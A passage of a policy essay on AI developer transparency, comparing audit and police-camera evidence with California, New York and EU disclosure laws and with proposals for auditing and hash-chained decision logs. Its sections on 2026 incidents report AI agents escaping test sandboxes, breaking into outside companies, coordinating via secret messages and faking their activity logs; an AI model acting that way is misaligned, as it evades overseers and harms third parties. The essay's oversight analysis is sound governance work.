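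Olken's results favour professional auditors, but the comparison was unequal. One treatment made an audit certain, while the other raised attendance by 40%, which meant perhaps 12 to 20 more people at a meeting in a village of about 2,500 adults. A stronger form of public scrutiny might have done better. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about disclosure rules that require developers to publish technical documents without ensuring that anybody checks them.

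### Who pays the auditor

Audits worked in Indonesia partly because the auditors didn't depend on the villages for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' readings with independent ones from the same places, usually taken within a couple of weeks. The auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look more believable. The study found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the auditors reported that only 7% did.

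Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented this. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their certification for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around, and many paid less than a proper set of measurements would have cost, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them. The regulator didn't believe the reports and barely looked at them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing partly that the regulator wasn't following them up.

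The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

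False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the plants in the new one, so the trial didn't succeed just by finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey of all the plants found that average pollution was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

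The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. An AI company that let someone else choose its auditor but still paid the auditor itself, with nobody repeating the auditor's tests, would be adopting only part of what worked in Gujarat. The old system shows that requiring qualifications and limiting auditors' years of service can fail when the audited organisation can still switch to another auditor. New York's police supervisors faced a similar conflict of interest when they reviewed their own department's street stops.

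### How far the results carry to a private company

| Setting | What others could see | Who checked | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Members' discussions, after five years | Anyone interested | Gain or loss of reputation |
| Vietnam's National Assembly | Delegates' questions and speeches, within a day | Newspaper readers and party officials | Loss of a seat or promotion |
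| Indonesian roads, with audits | Accounts and the finished road | Government auditors | Public embarrassment, repayment and, rarely, prosecution |
| Indonesian roads, with invitations | Officials' account of their spending | Unpaid villagers | Delay of the next payment |
| Gujarat's plants | Pollution readings | Auditors paid by the plant or, in the trial, from a central fund | Fines or closure |

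In these studies, checks on results worked better than publicity about discussions. But the successful checks also had paid auditors and usually a clearer penalty, so comparing the studies can't show which of these differences mattered. The comparisons within the Indonesian and Gujarat trials are more reliable, and both favour checkers who don't depend on the people they check.

Consequences probably matter as much as independence. In theory, transparency could do harm if nobody acts on what it reveals. Phan (2025) argues in *Safety in Numbers* that when accountability is weak, transparency can encourage corruption by changing officials' beliefs about its risks. Similarly, an AI company might learn from published reports that its competitors had broken their own safety rules without consequence.

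The Gujarat trial is the most relevant to AI developers, because it involved private companies that could save money by breaking a rule and were choosing their own auditors. An auditor there could measure particulates and compare the reading with a legal limit. Similarly, a second team could repeat an AI company's safety test on the same model if the company gave it access, but no similar measurement exists for whether an executive was right to release the model after seeing the result. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder with only a few frontier developers, since an auditor might hope to work for the same company later.

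The Indonesian villages were spending public money, so the government had an obvious right to inspect their accounts. A private developer could resist an audit in court and could afford better lawyers than a village. The increase in jobs for relatives suggests that audited organisations may behave worse in areas that auditors don't check. If auditors checked only the tests that a company runs before public release, the company could take more risks in internal deployment.

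The Fed is the closest match for a small group of senior people making difficult judgements. But the study measures how newcomers changed compared with veterans, so it can't show how publication affected Greenspan, who held the most power and whose position was most like a chief executive's. The Fed also follows a policy close to a federal open-meetings law, which stops the whole committee from settling matters privately in advance. Company executives usually face no such restriction, so they would probably find it easier than central bankers to keep a sensitive argument off the record, and worry about lawsuits may give them more reason to do so.

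The Bank of England tries to get the benefits of a transcript without making people afraid to speak. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015, the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues approve of this because prepared explanations should improve if the public will read them, while publishing the debate could discourage frankness. An AI company could similarly publish its reasons for a release. But if executives had hidden a known danger, the evidence would probably be in the debate, so an outside investigator would still need confidential access to a record of it.

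## What outsiders can now see of AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish some documents and report some incidents, but developers don't have to give outsiders anything as detailed as a police video. In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and these laws had little to do with how the public found out.

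### Three sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply with it by signing and following a code of practice.

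| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | In force |
| Main documents | Public safety framework, and a public report with each released model | The same | Safety framework and a report on each marketed model, both for the regulator |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | None beyond the framework |
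| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

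New York's legislators had first set the maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so some details may change. The European Commission gained its power to fine model developers in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California, where only the attorney general can sue.

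Under all three laws, the company is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, since usually nobody else knows about it. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. The version of the New York law that Hochul signed in December 2025 gave companies 72 hours after they determined that an incident had occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Under that wording, a company could investigate for weeks before deciding and still report on time. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

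SB 53 covers only a narrow range of incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. These three are death or injury because an intruder has stolen or altered a model, death or injury because a developer has lost control of its model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

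Even when a company reports an incident, the public may never hear about it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal through which developers file their reports. The state's public records law exempts these reports, much as South Carolina's law exempted police footage. Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year, but only from January 2027.

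The published documents are more useful to outsiders, who can compare what a company promised with what it says it did. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about the wording of OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders could raise the question, but six months later a state legislator who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection still said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

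A company can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see the change, but the law doesn't prevent it.

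SB 53 also doesn't require a dated record of who approved a model, what they knew or who objected. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, but executives could ignore that procedure without leaving any trace in the documents outsiders receive.

### What internal use escapes

The models a company uses internally may be riskier than the ones it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give staff versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code or start training new models. Customers and independent researchers can test the company's products, but they can't see its internal models or what those models are able to do.

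California's and New York's laws mention internal use, but they require a public report only when a company makes a model available to somebody else. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell, but keeps using it for research, therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it. Its framework must still cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they have used it or how much they rely on it.

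Kwon and Casper also describe how a model can change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more. But the company sets its own threshold for disclosing changes, and if it treats each one as minor, regulators may not learn of them until the next quarterly summary.

Even then, regulators receive a summary without the test results behind it, and neither state has an independent way to check it. This is like a police sergeant's quarterly summary of footage that nobody outside the department can watch. The summary required by SB 53 covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company can assess less and have less to summarise, as long as it follows its own framework. It can also propose a different reporting schedule.

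California doesn't keep a register of the companies its law covers. New York will require large developers to file a statement and renew it every two years. Officials will learn from these statements which companies to ask for records, but not which models those companies are running, so they will struggle to request records of models they don't know about.

European law may cover more internal use. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under its introductory text, a model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models doing real work, although nobody has yet tested that reading.

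They also say that regulators would normally receive only the high-level framework for an internal model, because the detailed report is due when a company puts a model on the market. But if an internal model counts as being on the market, its developer may owe the detailed report as well. A court or the Commission will probably have to settle this, and until then companies have an incentive to choose the reading that requires less of them.

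These gaps will matter more if companies keep their best models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release.

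Researchers who did not expect public release most often said that releasing such a model would help competitors. Another reason was that companies have limited computing power and may get more value from using it for their own research. Researchers who expected public release mostly pointed out that AI companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, so their views may not be typical.

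### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known incident of 2026 began during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents got internet access in June or July. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported.

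OpenAI had the first warning signs about two months before the public heard anything. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, says it is still unclear what the company knew and when. Staff may have seen the activity in May without understanding it.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support a bill that would create independent verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That slightly overstates this case, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. But without OpenAI's statement, the public might never have learned that its models were responsible. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, there might have been no announcement at all. KQED reports in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's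 AI Law* that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no similar duty applied to the company whose models did the hacking.

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That judgment is easy to defend for the three definitions that require harm, because there is no report that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion.

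It is less clear whether the fourth definition applies. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. If the exception doesn't apply, the answer would depend on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law has no guidance on how to judge that. Investigators published the finding about the faked logs only in late August, after the official had spoken.

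A shorter reporting deadline, like New York's, makes no difference if the event doesn't have to be reported. OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks. In early December, the governor was planning an order to speed up new safety rules, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

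### Records that nobody had read

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins within days of the announcement. Meta then disclosed a similar incident.

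Anthropic had the evidence all along, much as a police department has thousands of hours of video that no supervisor has watched. The delay came from how long it took someone to review it. SB 53 wouldn't have shortened the delay, because the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs discovers fewer incidents and has to report fewer, so the law gives it little reason to review its logs more carefully.

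Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its records when another company's trouble prompted it to, and for publishing what it found. The public still can't tell how thorough the search was. A company could check only the kind of test that had caused problems elsewhere and miss incidents that started in some other way.

### Investigators with limited access

OpenAI also let two outside AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. They reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their report gave far more detail than any of the laws would have produced.

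But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. They could therefore say very little about what OpenAI's managers did, although they could say a lot about the agents' actions. New York's police department set a similar condition when it gave video to the city's civilian review board.

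OpenAI had reason to set some limits, since a published account of its weak points could help attackers. That would justify keeping parts of the findings confidential, but it is a weaker reason for excluding management's decisions from the investigation altogether.

The faked logs also complicate the comparison with police cameras. An officer can leave a camera off but normally can't edit the video. If agents can write to the log that is supposed to record their actions, the log is closer to an officer's own report than to video, and an outsider needs a second record to check it against.

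In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI then reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

### What reporters found out

Some information came out without the company's consent. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it about four months after it happened, and more than a month after OpenAI began publishing details of the Hugging Face attack. A company's openness about one incident is therefore weak evidence that it has disclosed others.

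On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

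Outsiders heard the employees' judgement of the models, but would need the test results to check it. Employees who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, or know only some of the facts. But neither company dismissed the concern in the response Axios reported. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

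If a company stops releasing its strongest models because they are too hard to control, it no longer has to publish the reports that SB 53 requires with each release. The public could then know least about the models that most worry the company's staff.

SB 53 gives little protection to employees who want to tell the public about a danger, though other laws might protect them. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except any who are accused in them. The channel could help when executives don't know about a danger, but it would help less when they have already decided to accept it.

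### Subpoenas and official questions

A government agency with subpoena power can demand records that a company might not volunteer. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

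Documents and testimony from the FTC's investigation could reveal what managers knew and decided, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. So far, the public has mostly learned that the investigation exists. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential while it investigates. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may focus more on whether a company misled its customers than on whether an executive took too much risk with an internal model.

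Officials without a subpoena have had less success. Members of Congress demanded key records about the hack from OpenAI, to little avail, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe's much larger fines may not apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

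The Commission and the attorney general began asking about these break-ins after the public knew about them. They can use their powers to get more detail about a known incident, but as Kwon and Casper point out, an official must first know what to ask for and whom to ask.

### Incidents that never came out

Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that remain undisclosed. For those that a company finds and announces itself, the number that the public hears about is roughly:

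*known incidents = actual incidents × share the company detects × share of those it discloses*

Publishing more can make a careful company look worse than a careless one, just as better reporting made New York's street stops look less lawful. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those, so the public hears about 12. Another has 60, detects 20% and discloses 25% of those, so the public hears about three. The second developer looks four times safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

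In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies that have stayed silent have better security, are worse at detecting failures or have chosen not to disclose them.

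The known cases are also an unusual sample, because the break-ins all affected another organisation that could have noticed them. When an agent deletes safety results or gets around a control entirely inside its developer, there is no outside victim to notice, much as an unlawful stop that ends without an arrest may leave no paperwork. Such incidents could be far more common than break-ins, or very rare.

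The run of disclosures in the summer of 2026 doesn't show that incidents suddenly became more frequent. Anthropic found its three break-ins months after they happened, in a search prompted by OpenAI's announcement. More capable models may well have caused more incidents, but more searching would produce the same run of announcements.

It is just as hard to tell whether publicity changed what the companies did. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. Public pressure may have encouraged these decisions, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop after its models escaped a test and attacked another company. It might have done the same if nobody outside had heard about the attack.

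## Proposals for logging AI developers' decisions, tested against the evidence

The laws now in force give regulators summaries and some incident reports, but no dated record of who approved a risky decision, what they knew or who objected. Five proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let outsiders see more. None is mainly a plan for logging decisions, and they address dangers ranging from careless testing to a chief executive who uses AI to seize power. The camera studies suggest judging all five by what triggers a record, who holds it, who reads it and what can happen as a result.

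### What the proposals contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for companies to answer about the models they use internally: what the models can do, what work they do, how closely people supervise that work, what safeguards exist, and how the company governs the models' use. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For now, the company would decide which details to publish.

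The proposal includes a short list of four questions to start with if the full list is too much. One is what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, which would give outsiders a number to follow over time. Neither list includes a question about who approved a particular deployment or whether anybody objected.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on decisions. It uses "handoff" to mean companies' gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, first the work itself, then the checking of it, and eventually the decisions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the most consequential decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating those soon.

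One proposal is for the US government to set a reporting standard, with independent checks on what companies report. Each company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and describe any case in which an agent made one anyway. It would also plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a hidden back door in code, and report how many got past both software and human reviewers. Finally, it would report how long people take to fix a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

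Any log needs a definition of what counts as a decision, and a list of reserved decisions would supply one in advance. But a human signature doesn't prove that a human decided. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting, and therefore suggest giving managers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the managers reject. This doubt about who decided doesn't arise with police cameras, because the officer on film is the person who acts.

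*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits at four levels. The audits would cover the whole company, because an audit limited to its best-known product could miss a riskier model that only staff use.

| Level | Length | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
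| 2 | Months | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

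In January 2026, they recommended the lowest level for every frontier developer and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the top two levels might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the only one of the five proposals already written as legislation. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still a proposal in November. The newsletter Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, describes the bill's two kinds of check. A yearly audit would determine whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

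The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to tell them. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or internal use.

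The bill also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so an escape like OpenAI's would probably qualify. But its sections on reporting and verification don't require a dated record of each decision. A company would choose its own verifier, as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors, although the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence.

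*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to seize power. It recommends that AI companies log and review how their own people use their models. They would also share information about the models' abilities and use with many of their employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The paper also proposes that AI systems alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup.

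| Proposal | What triggers a record | Who holds it | Who reads it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | 90 days, or a change the company considers significant | The company | The public, with details for regulators and evaluators | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Pistillo and colleagues | A government reporting standard | The company, with reports to government | Officials and independent assessors | Government intervention, if the law allows it |
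| Brundage and colleagues | A schedule, major changes and, at higher levels, continuous monitoring | Mostly the company | Auditors, with a summary for the public | A critical audit report |
| FRONTIER Act | Six months, or a verifier's new finding | The company and the verifier | The Commerce Department, with an edited version for the public | Fines and, in extreme cases, suspension |
| Forethought | Internal use of AI | The company | Employees, officials, legislators and auditors | Intervention by any of them |

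### One decision, reported or sampled

Suppose 200 researchers at an AI company use an unreleased model. The safety team plants 40 flaws in the model's work, and the company's monitoring misses 12 of them. The team asks for another month to improve the monitoring. On 3 March, the chief executive refuses, opens the model to all 3,000 staff and lets its agents edit the code that trains future models.

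If the company only has to publish summaries, it first decides whether this change is significant. If it decides the change isn't, its next report could be almost three months away. In that report, the company might truthfully say that about 3,000 people have access, that agents help with coding and research, and that it has tested its monitoring, without mentioning the 12 missed flaws or the refused request.

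Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify such reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a written statement against them. That is a fair argument about false statements, but a company takes much less risk by leaving something out. In September 2026, a coalition told Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

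Automatic logs would leave the company less choice about what to record. The software that controls access to the model would write an entry as soon as the chief executive's approval took effect, even if nobody thought the change significant. An auditor who saw the entry could ask for the test results and interview the safety team, roughly as Brundage and colleagues envisage at their second level.

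The camera studies give some support for this step, though the departments that gave officers little choice about recording may also have supervised them better. A company that keeps its own log can still take months to hand it over, as New York's police did with video.

### How many entries an auditor must check

Auditors can't read everything, so they usually check a random sample. If a share *p* of the entries in a large log record bad decisions, and an auditor checks *n* entries, then:

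*chance of finding at least one bad decision = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1% of logged decisions are bad, an auditor who checks 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad decision. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises any bad decision they check and that the log includes all bad decisions. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

| If 1% of decisions are bad | 100 checks | 300 checks |
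|---|---|---|
| The company logs every decision and the auditor recognises every bad one | 63% | 95% |
| The auditor recognises only half of the bad ones | 39% | 78% |
| The company never logs nine-tenths of the bad ones | 10% | 26% |
| The company never logs any of the bad ones | 0% | 0% |

Auditing a larger sample of decisions can make up for an inattentive auditor, but not for one who approves everything, as New York's supervisors did when they reviewed street stops. It also can't make up for decisions that the company never logs.

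Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single serious decision. Suppose the company's access system logs 5,000 entries in three months, and only one records a bad decision. An auditor who checks 100 entries has a 2% chance of finding it, and one who checks 300 has a 6% chance. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 4,750.

Sampling log entries works better for common failings, such as engineers routinely skipping a required test, than for rare and serious decisions. For those, it makes more sense to decide in advance which kinds matter most and check every decision of those kinds. If only 40 of a log's 5,000 entries record decisions to give more people or agents access to an unreleased model, an auditor can read all 40.

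### What a hash chain proves

If the model later causes an accident, somebody at the company might want to rewrite the entry for 3 March. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

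*hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Here *H* is the calculation that produces the code. The hashes below are made up and shortened to four characters, while real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Model available to 200 staff | 5d10 | 7f3a |
| 42 | Chief executive extends access to 3,000 staff | 7f3a | c21e |
| 43 | Agents may edit training code | c21e | 09bd |

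If someone changes entry 42 to say that the safety team approved the extension, its hash changes from c21e to, say, a884. Entry 43 still contains c21e, so anyone who checks the chain can see that the hashes don't match. Deleting entry 42 would also break the chain.

However, a company that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 42 onwards, and the new chain would look consistent, so somebody outside the company must keep a copy of a recent hash. If an outsider received 09bd on the evening of 3 March, the company could not rewrite the first 43 entries without the outsider noticing. Forethought suggests a similar precaution for models, in which a company would hash a model right after training and store the hash in several safe places, so that people could later check whether anyone had tampered with the model.

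A hash chain can't reveal that someone failed to log a decision. If the chief executive gives permission by phone and an engineer lets colleagues use an existing account, the chain stays intact but has no record of the decision. A hash chain also can't show whether an entry was true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, and a hash chain would have preserved the faked parts along with the rest.

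An auditor needs a second record to find missing entries, just as the dispatcher's list of calls can be used to find missing police video. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how a company uses its computing power, which could reveal a training run or model that the company hasn't mentioned. In the example, the log might list 200 users while the servers were handling requests from thousands. The access system could also be built to provide the model only after it has written the log entry, although an administrator might find a way around it.

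### Outside custody and fixed triggers

Under a stricter regime, the access system would send a copy of each entry to an outside custodian before the logged change took effect. The company and its regulator would agree in advance which entries require a review. These might include entries for giving more than 500 people access to an unreleased model, letting agents edit training code, or overruling a written objection from the safety team.

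The decision of 3 March would meet all three conditions. A reviewer would have to examine it within, say, seven days and could demand the test results and the safety team's request. An outsider would then learn by mid-March about the 12 missed flaws, before anyone knew how the decision would turn out.

None of the five proposals contains this whole arrangement. The FRONTIER Act includes the outside reviewer and some fixed deadlines, the highest level in Brundage and colleagues' proposal includes logs that reveal tampering, and Forethought wants several independent groups to have the information. Some camera evidence supports parts of the arrangement, since footage helped investigators in New York and Chicago settle complaints. But no study appears to have tested whether outside custody makes people behave better.

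Fixed triggers would also give the company a reason to stay just below them. For example, it could extend access to 450 people at a time, unless the rule counted the total. In Rocinha, some officers apparently avoided encounters so they wouldn't have to film them. Similarly, a safety team might stop putting objections in writing if each one prompted an outside review, especially if the chief executive disliked such reviews.

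The reviewer would also need some power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must tell its verifier how it will respond to recommendations, and it can face a fine if it doesn't reply. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when the company must make the recommended changes. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use only if the risk were imminent and catastrophic, and the risk from monitoring that misses 12 of 40 flaws might not meet that standard. A verifier that correctly objected to the decision of 3 March could therefore be unable to change it.

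Outside custody of the log matters most if the danger comes from the company's own leaders. They could shut down the company's own log or ignore what it shows, as São Paulo's new leaders may have done with police footage. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards, but argues that a company leader could not remove some of them, such as government oversight. A chief executive could stop sending entries to an outside custodian, but the custodian would notice that they had stopped.

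### Where the comparison with police breaks down

The United States has thousands of police departments, but very few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. One of the bill's sponsors said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Readers may therefore be able to guess which company an anonymous incident report describes. Auditors may also depend on two or three clients for most of their income. But a regulator could examine every major decision at five companies, which no police supervisor could do for a whole city.

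The bill lets officials raise its thresholds, including the one for computing power used to train a model, but not lower them. If companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the rules.

AI catastrophes are also much rarer than police use of force, and could do far more harm. A police department can learn from hundreds of incidents a year and discipline an officer after repeated complaints, but an AI company might get no second chance after a catastrophe. A fine of $1 million a day would not make up for thousands of deaths. Reviewers therefore need to see dangerous decisions early, even if the public sees them later.

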